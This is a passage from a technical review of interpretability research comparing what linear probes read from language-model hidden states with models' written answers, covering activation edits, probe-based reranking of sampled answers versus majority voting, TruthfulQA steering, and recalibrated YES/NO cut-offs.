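| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.4% | 38.7% | 27.6% | 13.5% |

Across all thirteen models, the trained probe could read the right token in 25 to 31% of failures, and the control could in 10 to 15%. Model size makes little difference.

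The three methods often disagree about which failures are readable. In the eight older models, only 10 to 16% of failures were readable by all three, though this is more than chance would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates in the table would give an overlap of about 5% if the methods were independent, but the actual overlap is 13.4%.

The correct token and the decoys come from the same dataset, so the correct token can't outrank the decoys just by looking like a database entry. But the decoys are much easier to outrank than the wrong answers a model writes itself. A readable token has outranked a few random answers of the same type, which may not include the token the model chose.

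A method could also pick the right answer over the decoys without using the subject of the question. Some answers are common for their relation, as large cities are for birthplaces. Each token appears at most once among the decoys, so common answers may appear more often as the right answer than as a decoy. A method that favours common answers would then score above the one in nine expected by chance. The probe with random labels can't learn this preference, so it doesn't rule this explanation out. Hiding the subject from the model would test the explanation.

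### How a rival token wins

At the final layer, the outcome depends on the margin between two logits:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

In a failure, the margin is negative, or zero if a tie goes to the rival. To see where it comes from, Ruscio and Thompson split the final hidden state h into the average over all questions and the deviation for this question. Multiplying each part by the output matrix splits the margin in the same way:

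margin = baseline margin + question-specific margin

The baseline margin favoured the rival in 67 to 82% of failures in the eight older models and in 75 to 85% in the Qwen3 models. In the older models, it averaged between −1.1 and −2.0. A margin of that size makes the rival about three to eight times as probable as the right token before any effect of the specific question. Part of this advantage comes from how the rival is chosen, because it is the alternative with the highest logit, and tokens with a high baseline are more often in that position.

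Token frequency is part of the explanation. Common tokens start with an advantage because the baseline logits correlate with the logarithm of token frequency in ordinary text, at about 0.5 to 0.57. But this advantage alone rarely decides the outcome. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency from the final hidden state, the right token came first in only 1.7 to 5.4% of the older models' failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% when they removed an equally large component in a random direction. In the Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction helped no more than removing the random component.

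Increasing the support for the right token works much better than reducing the support for its rival. A token's logit grows as the hidden state extends further along that token's row in the output matrix. Ruscio and Thompson moved the hidden state along the right token's row until it reached the median level for questions that the model answers correctly. In the older models, this put the right token first in 83 to 92% of failures. Reducing the rival token's support to its typical level in successful answers put the right token first in only 3 to 8%, presumably because other wrong tokens were still ahead.

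The edit was less effective in small Qwen3 models. It put the right token first in 47% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 14-billion-parameter model. When the edit didn't work, the original rival token nearly always still had a higher logit than the right one. Similar tokens have similar rows, so boosting one can also boost the other.

These high success rates aren't evidence that the model had stored the answer. The edit uses the right answer, which wouldn't be available in normal use, and a strong enough edit can produce almost any token. The edit was also no more effective when the right token was readable in the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens to pair readable and unreadable failures with similar margins. The readable ones recovered less often in all thirteen models, by 7 to 31 points, and the difference was statistically significant in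 eight. A token's readability therefore doesn't just reflect how close the model came to writing it.

The first version of the paper mistakenly normalised the final hidden state twice, which affected these results. For the eight older models, the top token computed from that state matched the model's own top token only 16 to 88% of the time. In the corrected version, the match is 96 to 100%. Ruscio and Thompson originally reported that boosting the right token almost never worked for Qwen2.5-3B. The success rate in the corrected version is 90.7%, although they also changed the prompts and the selection of questions.

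In the Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson removed the right token's direction from the hidden state at the middle layer where the token was most readable. This lowered the final margin by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than removing a random direction did, so the model uses at least some of the information that the logit lens reads.

Ruscio and Thompson also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt layout and wrongly with another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". They copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt into the failing one. The right token then ranked first in 56 to 90% of cases, compared with 0 to 23% when the copied state came from a different question. They tested only 18 to 60 such prompt pairs per model, all selected because the model could already answer with one of the layouts.

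### Why the right first token is not enough

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit during generation. They changed the hidden state only for the first token, then let the model continue without further edits.

| Model | Right first token | Full answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 33.0% |
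| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 37.1% |

Both columns give shares of failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least 47% of the failures began with the right token after the edit and still ended in a wrong answer. Most of the correct answers result from the edit itself. The edit was applied with a rule that the first token must contain a letter or digit, but in the Qwen3 models that rule alone gave a correct answer in only 1.5 to 5% of failures.

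Many names share a first token. If the right answer is Marie Curie and the edit makes the model write "Marie", the model may well continue with "Antoinette". Each later token depends on a new hidden state that the edit doesn't change directly, so a wrong token can again be more likely than the right one at any later step.

"Volvo Buses" shows that this can happen late in an answer. Gemma gave the complete answer "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so it begins with "Volvo" at least that often. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of at most 2 in a million, so after "Volvo" it continues with "Buses" at most about once in 5,000 times. Forcing Gemma to begin with "Volvo" would give an acceptable answer but almost never produce the gold answer.

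## Choosing among sampled answers with a probe

Ruscio and Thompson's edit works only if someone already knows the right answer. A more practical way to use a probe is reranking, in which the model answers the same question many times and the answer that the probe scores highest is returned. Reranking tests whether a probe's better ranking leads to more correct answers. On factual questions, the gains over greedy decoding range from 0 to 8 percentage points, and choosing the most common sampled answer often does about as well.

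### The procedure and its baselines

To rerank, researchers sample N answers to a question, score each with the probe, and return the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, and the probe never gets the gold answer.

Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. The probe picked Blaenavon, whereas a majority vote would have picked Caerleon. Orgad and colleagues selected this example because the probe succeeded, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

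| Method | What it returns | Result for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The answer built from the most probable token at each step | Very probably Caerleon |
| Random pick | Any of the samples, with equal chance | Blaenavon 1 time in 30 |
| Majority vote | The most frequent answer | Caerleon |
| Highest likelihood | The sample with the highest answer likelihood | Very probably Caerleon |
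| Probe | The sample with the highest probe score | Blaenavon |
| Oracle | A correct sample whenever there is one | Blaenavon |

The oracle needs the gold answer, so nobody can use it in practice, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the samples. If each sample has a 3% chance of being correct, the oracle is right 60% of the time with 30 samples and practically always with 1,000. It overstates a model's knowledge, because a model that guesses among many names will eventually produce the right one.

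Majority voting doesn't keep improving like this. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that as N grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions where that answer is correct. Choosing by likelihood has nearly the same limit, except that a vote can add up different wordings of one answer. A probe could select a correct answer that the model seldom writes, such as Blaenavon, but neither of these methods can.

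### Thirty samples

Orgad and colleagues used their error-detection probes, which read the last token of the exact answer, to rerank sampled answers. They drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1 from two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of arithmetic word problems, and Winobias, where the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to despite gender stereotypes that can mislead it.

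| Dataset and model | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe | Probe's lead over the best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% | −3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral-7B | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% | +11 |
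| Arithmetic, Llama-3-8B | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% | +13 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7B | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% | +14 |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% | +11 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% | +2 |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% | +7 |

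TriviaQA is the only one of the three tasks that mainly tests stored facts. For the Mistral-7B base model, choosing with the probe does slightly worse there than greedy decoding and 3 points worse than voting. Orgad and colleagues write that choosing with the probe improves accuracy on all three tasks, which is true of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model in their main text, but not of this base model. Across the four models, the probe beats voting on TriviaQA by an average of less than 1 point.

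The probes for the base models aren't necessarily worse at choosing. On TriviaQA, the probe beats a random pick by 8 and 10 points for the base models and by 7 and 6 for the instruction-tuned ones. But sampling at temperature 1 lowers accuracy by 8 or 9 points compared with greedy decoding for the base models, and by at most 2 for the instruction-tuned ones. A base model's probe therefore has to make up a larger loss before it can improve on greedy decoding.

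The arithmetic results show why greedy decoding can be a misleading baseline. Choosing among sampled answers with the probe raises Mistral-7B's accuracy from 25% with greedy decoding to 60%, but a vote among the same samples already reaches 49%, so the probe adds only 11 of the 35 points over voting. Even a random sample is right more often than the greedy answer, so greedy decoding must work badly here.

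On Winobias, both base models are less accurate with voting than with greedy decoding. Choosing answers with the probe raises their accuracy 14 and 11 points above greedy decoding, perhaps partly because the probe was trained on labelled examples.

### A thousand samples

Gekhman and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 1,000 answers they had sampled for each closed-book question. Their probe is better suited to this task because they trained it on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

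| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the gold answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Oracle | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

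The probe is the best usable method for all three models. Gekhman and colleagues report an average relative gain of 12% over greedy decoding, which is 2.5 percentage points.

Perfect choice among the samples would raise accuracy from 21.2% to 44.3%, a gain of 23.1 points. The share of this that a method recovers is

share recovered = (method's accuracy − greedy accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − greedy accuracy)

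The probe recovers 2.5 of the possible 23.1 points, or 11%. Likelihood alone recovers 1.1 points, or 5%, and a majority vote recovers 0.8 points, or 3%. Nearly half of the probe's gain is therefore available without hidden states, and the probe adds the other 1.4 points. The probe recovers 15% of the possible gain for Llama and 16% for Mistral, but only 4% for Gemma.

Out of every 100 questions, the probe selects a correct answer for about 24. For another 20 or 21, the model generated at least one correct answer, but the probe selected a wrong one. For the remaining 56, no sampled answer was correct. In some of the 20 or 21 cases, the correct answer was probably a lucky guess, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, and no probe could be expected to recognise it.

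The 32.0% figure counts the inserted gold answers, so it isn't an achievable accuracy. It shows that a better way of generating candidates could raise accuracy by up to 8.3 points with the same probe, provided the probe doesn't score the gold answers higher just because of their form.

For Gemma, the probe beats the likelihood by only half a point, a net difference of about nine questions out of 1,735. For Llama and Mistral, the difference is more than 30 questions each. The significance tests compare each method with greedy decoding, so they don't show whether Gemma's nine-question difference could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the output score that came closest to the probe when Gekhman and colleagues ranked all the candidates. Asking the model whether each sample is correct might therefore have recovered some of the same 1.4 points.

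### Why better ranking adds so few correct answers

On K, the share of correctly ordered pairs, the probe beat the best output score by a relative average of 40%. Its lead in accuracy is much smaller because reranking depends only on which answer comes first. A single wrong answer that scores above every correct one is enough to make the choice wrong, and each question has more than 200 different candidates.

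The bell-curve model from the TruthfulQA section gives a rough estimate of how severe this is. Suppose there is one correct answer and 230 wrong ones with independent scores.

| Correct answer beats one wrong answer | Correct answer beats all 230 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 33% |
| 99% | 68% |

If scores were independent, a probe that orders 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above all 230 wrong ones only 18% of the time. Real scores aren't independent. For example, the scores for "BMW" and "BMW Group" are likely to rise and fall together. If the 230 wrong answers behaved like 50 independent ones, the probe would rank the correct answer first about 35% of the time. Many questions also have several wordings of the right answer in the list, which further raises the chance that a correct one ranks first. The actual probe picks a correct answer on 53% of the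 questions with at least one correct sample.

Sampling more answers raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also adds wrong answers, any of which the probe might score highest.

### Newer models that reason before answering

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the largest model in these factual tests. Both write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers drew 32 samples per question at temperature 0.6 on TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions from web searches) and SimpleQA-Verified. They measured single-sample accuracy separately, with ten samples per question.

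| Dataset and model | One sample | Majority | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 72.9% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B | 26.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open, Qwen3-14B | 44.0% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Qwen3-14B | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| TriviaQA, Ministral-3-8B | 66.4% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% |
| EntityQuestions, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% |
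| NQ-open, Ministral-3-8B | 37.0% | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Ministral-3-8B | 6.1% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% |

Voting is more accurate than the probe in five of the eight comparisons, and the probe is more accurate in the other three. On average, a single sample is right about 35% of the time, the answer chosen by the probe 38.1%, the answer chosen by voting 38.7% and the answer chosen by the oracle 54.6%. Voting recovers slightly more of the possible gain than the probe does, without using hidden states.

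Drawing more samples soon stopped improving the probe's choices. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, going from 16 to 32 samples raised the oracle's accuracy from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the probe's stayed at 77.8% and the vote's rose by only 0.3 points. Reading a different layer didn't help much either, as the probe's accuracy at choosing answers varied by 3 points across all 40 layers.

The probe's pooled AUC of 0.948 on TriviaQA for Qwen3-14B mostly reflects question difficulty, which helps explain why the gain was small. Among answers to the same question, its AUC over all four datasets was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for how often the model gave each answer. For Ministral-3-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.637 and that of answer frequency was 0.669. The choice also matters only when the samples include both correct and incorrect answers, which was true of just 266 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions with ten samples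 from Qwen3-14B.

These results are less favourable to probes than those of Gekhman and colleagues, and the probe's design may be one reason. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA answers without pairing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. They read the hidden state just before the final answer begins because that position gave stable results across models, datasets and temperatures. A probe built for choosing among answers could do better. But the models here are also stronger and more recent than those Gekhman and colleagues used, and the probe only ties with voting even on TriviaQA, where it was trained.

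Voting and confidence scores can work together. In a weighted vote, each sample adds its confidence to the total for its answer:

total for answer a = sum of the confidence scores of all samples that give a

A weighted vote adds up the confidence of the samples behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If nine samples give one answer with a confidence of 0.3 each and a tenth gives another with 0.9, the totals are 2.7 and 0.9, so the weighted vote returns the common answer, while picking the most confident sample returns the rare one. The researchers tested this with a version of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. With 16 samples on TriviaQA, a plain vote was right 78.6% of the time, the most confident sample 77.8% and the weighted vote 79.1%. The half-point difference between the weighted and plain votes could be due to chance.

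### Filtering answers instead of choosing one

A probe can also be used to discard answers that are probably wrong. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 example questions in the prompt, and kept the answers that a probe scored as more than 50% likely to be true. The probe was trained on simple true and false statements, not trivia questions. Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. Filtering kept 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those kept were correct.

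The increase of almost 9 points isn't directly comparable with reranking gains, most of which are smaller. Filtering can't add a correct answer, but it can raise accuracy by discarding every answer to a hard question, whereas reranking must return one answer to each question. The three percentages imply that the probe kept 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the incorrect ones. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers, it would label about 64% correctly. Servedio and colleagues found a somewhat lower 59% on statements that Llama 2 had written for TriviaQA, though they kept only questions that the model got right about half the time.

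Bao and colleagues compare the filter only with keeping every answer. A cut-off on answer likelihood, or on how many of the 20 samples agree, might have removed as many wrong answers.

### A selector that sees only length and format

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran the kind of control that the factual tests lack. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It was given synthetic logic problems, in which it had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question and looked at the 39 test questions where some of the sampled answers were correct and others incorrect.

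| Way of choosing | Correct picks, any four answers (39 questions) | Correct picks, four readable answers (32 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick, expected | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Length and format only | 35 | 24 |
| Probe | 34 | 27 |

In the first test, the probe did far better than chance, but a selector that used no hidden states did just as well. It used the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it hit the token limit. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one sample gave no answer the grading program could read, usually because the model ran out of tokens. In 26 of those groups, avoiding such samples was enough to guarantee a correct pick.

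Kirin then resampled until every question had four readable answers. This removed the shortcut, and the probe still beat chance. It picked a correct answer on three more questions than the selector based on length and format, but with 32 questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

Probes for factual questions may also rely on length or format, though this result is about logic and doesn't show that they do. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, three of the 30 samples gave no answer. A probe can gain accuracy by ranking such samples last, and a vote could do the same by leaving them out. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, Llama and Mistral could reply "None" and gained more than 3 points from the probe, while Gemma couldn't and gained 1. If the candidates included "None", ranking it last might explain some of the difference,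 although three models are too few to tell.

### Where probes do better, and what they cost

Probes do better on problems that require written reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a linear scorer that reads every token of a solution instead of one. For each token t, it computes a score rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1 from the hidden states of all layers, and then takes the weighted average:

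R = (sum of gₜ × rₜ) / (sum of gₜ)

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.2% with one sample. Using this scorer to choose among sampled answers raised accuracy to 55.4% with 4 samples, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64. The best of seven reward models, which are separate language models that score the written text, reached 53.4% with 64 samples. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the scorer reached 90.6% with 64 samples and the best reward model reached 91.0%.

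The gains may be larger for long solutions than for short names because a long solution gives a probe much more information, including the steps that contain errors. But the main comparison is with reward models rather than majority voting, which does well on arithmetic in Orgad and colleagues' results.

The scorer needs much less computation than a reward model. It has about 270,000 parameters, compared with 7 billion or more, and was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset with eight answers each. But it saves little compared with voting, because both methods need the same N samples, and generating them takes most of the computation. Scoring one answer with an ordinary probe takes a few thousand multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs billions for every token it generates.

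Before it can choose among answers, the probe needs access to hidden states, labelled answers to learn from, and a search for a good layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared 1,760 combinations of layer and settings for Qwen3-14B. A vote needs none of this and works with any model that returns text.

Voting also requires deciding which answers are the same. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that this can take up to about N² comparisons for N answers, and that in mathematics, where formulas that look different can be equal, it sometimes takes as long as generating the answers. Comparing every pair takes 435 comparisons for 30 samples and nearly 500,000 for 1,000. This matters less for factual questions, because ignoring capital letters and punctuation is usually enough to match short names.

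The number of samples drawn per question affects how many samples each additional correct answer takes more than the choice between a probe and a vote does. Gekhman and colleagues' probe raised accuracy by 2.5 points with 1,000 samples per question, which is about 40,000 samples for each additional correct answer. With 32 samples per question, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B needed roughly 1,000 samples per additional correct answer with the probe and 900 with a vote. The questions and models differ, but most of the difference comes from drawing 30 times as many samples for a similar gain.

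A probe could save computation by stopping bad answers early, whereas a vote needs finished answers. Kirin tried this on 180 harder logic questions. The model started six answers to each question and, after 80 tokens, finished only the two that the probe scored highest. The final answer was whichever of those two then scored higher. This was right 45.6% of the time, against 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing among them with the probe. The 5-point lead could be chance, and early stopping didn't save computation, because the model wrote 868 tokens per question instead of 814.

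## How prompting, decoding and calibration shrink the gap

In most of these comparisons, the probe learned from labelled answers while the model got a single plain prompt. Part of the gap could therefore come from the prompt, the cut-off between "yes" and "no", or the decoding method. Researchers have tried to correct for each of these, and on some yes-or-no tasks a simple correction removes most of the gap. It can't do the same when the task is to rank answers to a factual question, but the main study of that task didn't adjust the output scores using labelled examples, which the probe had.

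### Worked examples and steering on TruthfulQA

LLaMA-7B wrote true answers to 31.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, while the best probe labelled 83.3% of the reference answers correctly. Li and colleagues tried three ways of improving the written answers, and gave each method the labelled answers to 5% of the questions (about 41).

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples into the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. Here the examples came from TruthfulQA itself, so they showed the model what kind of trap to expect. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights on the same answers. The third method, steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Li and colleagues picked the 48 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose probes were most accurate. For each head they found the direction θ that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. At every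 token, they then changed the head's output x to

x + α × σ × θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength. They used an α of 15, which pushes each head 15 standard deviations towards "true". The push is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any particular fact.

| LLaMA-7B with | True answers | True and informative | True option ranked first |
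|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Steering and few-shot prompting produce almost equally many true answers, but practically all the few-shot answers were informative, compared with about 89% of the steered ones. These figures are inferred from the middle column, which is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Stronger steering makes the model write "I have no comment" more often, which TruthfulQA counts as true. When the few-shot examples are already in the prompt, steering adds only 1.9 points to the combined score.

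Gains are smaller in the last column, which shows how often the true option ranks first. Steering barely changes this rate, even though it makes the written answers much more truthful. Few-shot prompting raises the rate by about 7 points. By the bell-curve estimate, the probe would rank the true option first about 77% of the time, so few-shot prompting reduces the gap on this measure from about 51 points to 44 or 45. For written answers, it reduces the gap from the probe's 83.3% from 52 points to 34. The probe also had far more labelled answers than fit into LLaMA-7B's prompt.

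The combined score depends heavily on the choice of direction. In a separate test that used half of the questions to find the directions, the score was 42.3% with the difference between average true and false outputs, 34.8% with the probe's own weights and 31.2% with a random direction. So the direction the probe uses to tell true answers from false ones works fairly poorly for making the model write true answers.

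Steering produced larger gains in Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from LLaMA-7B. When half of the questions were used to find the steering directions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna. Li and colleagues don't report few-shot results for these two models, so it is unclear whether examples in the prompt would have helped as much.

The TruthfulQA directions also raised accuracy slightly on ordinary factual questions, where LLaMA-7B had to give the correct answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which come from web searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The gain on Natural Questions only brings the model up to about the level of guessing.

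### A cut-off in the wrong place

Qwen3-0.6B's results on the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues are the clearest case of a gap that a simple correction mostly removes. The model answered YES to all 1,200 problems, while a probe ranked them with an AUC of 0.964. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, so the experiment tests reasoning, not recall of stored facts.

Villuri and colleagues call the model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO the margin. The model writes YES whenever the margin is above zero. The average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none of the 1,200 margins is below zero. Valid conclusions still tend to have larger margins than corrupted ones, and the margin has an AUC of 0.887. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and a corrupted one has a margin of 2.4, the model writes YES to both.

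The correction is to write YES only when the margin between the YES and NO logits exceeds a higher cut-off. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on 29 of the problems' 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted value was about 2.93. Because a difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, this model should write YES only if YES is at least e^2.93, or about 19, times as probable as NO. This change raises accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

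The correction doesn't need labels. Half of the conclusions are valid, so one can put the cut-off at the median margin, which also gives 81.0%.

By the bell-curve conversion, the margin's AUC of 0.887 corresponds to 80% accuracy at the best cut-off, and the probe's AUC of 0.964 corresponds to 90%. The measured accuracies are close to these, at 81.0% for the corrected margin and 89.8% for the probe. So of the original gap of almost 40 points, 31 came from the position of the cut-off and about 9 from the probe's better ranking.

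Four worked examples in the prompt have nearly the same effect as the fitted cut-off. They move the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raise accuracy to 81.4%. The AUC of the margin hardly changes, going from 0.880 to 0.893 on the same problems. The examples therefore seem to have taught the model little logic and mostly got it to write NO about half the time. Unlike the cut-off, they also changed how some problems rank by margin, since the margins with and without examples have a rank correlation of 0.79.

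The gap is much smaller in larger models of the same family.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion one when it writes freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contain neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe with these written answers would show a gap unrelated to hidden states. When the probe is compared with the margin instead, its lead in AUC is only 0.008.

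A probe that is only slightly more accurate than the model overall can still be right on some of the problems the model gets wrong. Qwen3-4B got 82 problems wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe was also wrong on about 30 problems that the model had answered correctly, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%, only 1.8 points higher than the model's.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margin varied much less. A single badly placed cut-off can therefore make a model seem to know much less under one wording than under another.

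### Where moving the cut-off fails

Changing the cut-off can't fix some errors. When the prompt asked for B instead of YES and A instead of NO, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. This means the model ranked the problems almost perfectly, but in reverse. Reversing every answer would correct this.

The right cut-off also depends on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied the cut-off from one prompt wording to another, accuracy was 77 to 83% if the two wordings had similar average margins, and 63 to 75% if they didn't. Estimating the cut-off from meaningless placeholder problems, a method earlier researchers had used for other tasks, gave an accuracy of 55.9%.

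On the grid task, where an ant follows a list of moves, Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. For lists of two or three moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704, so the probe picked up information that the margin mostly lacked. For four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.538 and 0.581, so there was little to recover even with access to the hidden states.

Calibration closes less of the gap on factual questions than on the logic problems. After Burns and colleagues adjusted each model's cut-off in their two-option tests, a probe trained with labels still led by 16.5 points, although few of those tests depended on stored facts. On TruthfulQA, Liu, Chen and colleagues fitted a cut-off to LLaMA2-7b-chat's answer probabilities, and a probe still led by 26 points, though part of that lead may come from the style of the true answers.

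Reasoning before answering can raise accuracy more than a new cut-off. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, it got 90.2% of the logic problems right, well above the 81% available from a new cut-off on the original margin. The model needed this reasoning to match the probe, a linear classifier that got 89.8% from a single hidden-state vector taken before any reasoning.

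This probably doesn't carry over to factual questions, because a fact such as the name of someone's spouse usually can't be worked out in steps the way a logic problem can. *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning raises accuracy on closed-book questions, but it didn't include a probe for comparison. In the reranking tests on two reasoning models, the probe did no better than a majority vote.

### Looking further down the list of tokens

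Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, checked whether the right answer sits just below the token that greedy decoding picks. In one of their examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state, while "Olympia" also gets a high probability. Their measure is

Hits@k = questions with a matching token among the k most probable / all questions

The questions cover general knowledge from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, as well as films and books. The prompt tells the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it doesn't know. One of the prompt's two examples is a question about the capital of an invented place, with the answer "unsure".

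Tao and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B has a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% on DBpedia. The Hits@5 figure is inconsistent with their breakdown by subject popularity, which gives 48.3% for the most popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the rarest, because an average of these three can't exceed 48.3%. Either way, Hits@5 is much higher than Hits@1.

The bigger problem is that a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the gold answer, so "and" would match "Alexander". With 100 tokens to choose from, such accidental matches should be common. The following results are for the most popular DBpedia subjects.

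| Model | Correct answers, greedy decoding | Correct answers, "unsure" filtered out | Hits@5 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.2% | 2.4% | 23.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 16.7% | 32.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 16.0% | 18.3% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 57.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 17.3% | 20.1% | 54.5% | 90.1% |

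Qwen2-1.5B has a higher Hits@100 than Llama-2-70B, although Llama-2-70B is almost 50 times larger and answers 13 times as many questions correctly. On the rarest subjects, Qwen2-1.5B writes the right answer 0.6% of the time, but its Hits@100 is 70.8%. Such a small model is unlikely to have stored seven out of ten obscure facts.

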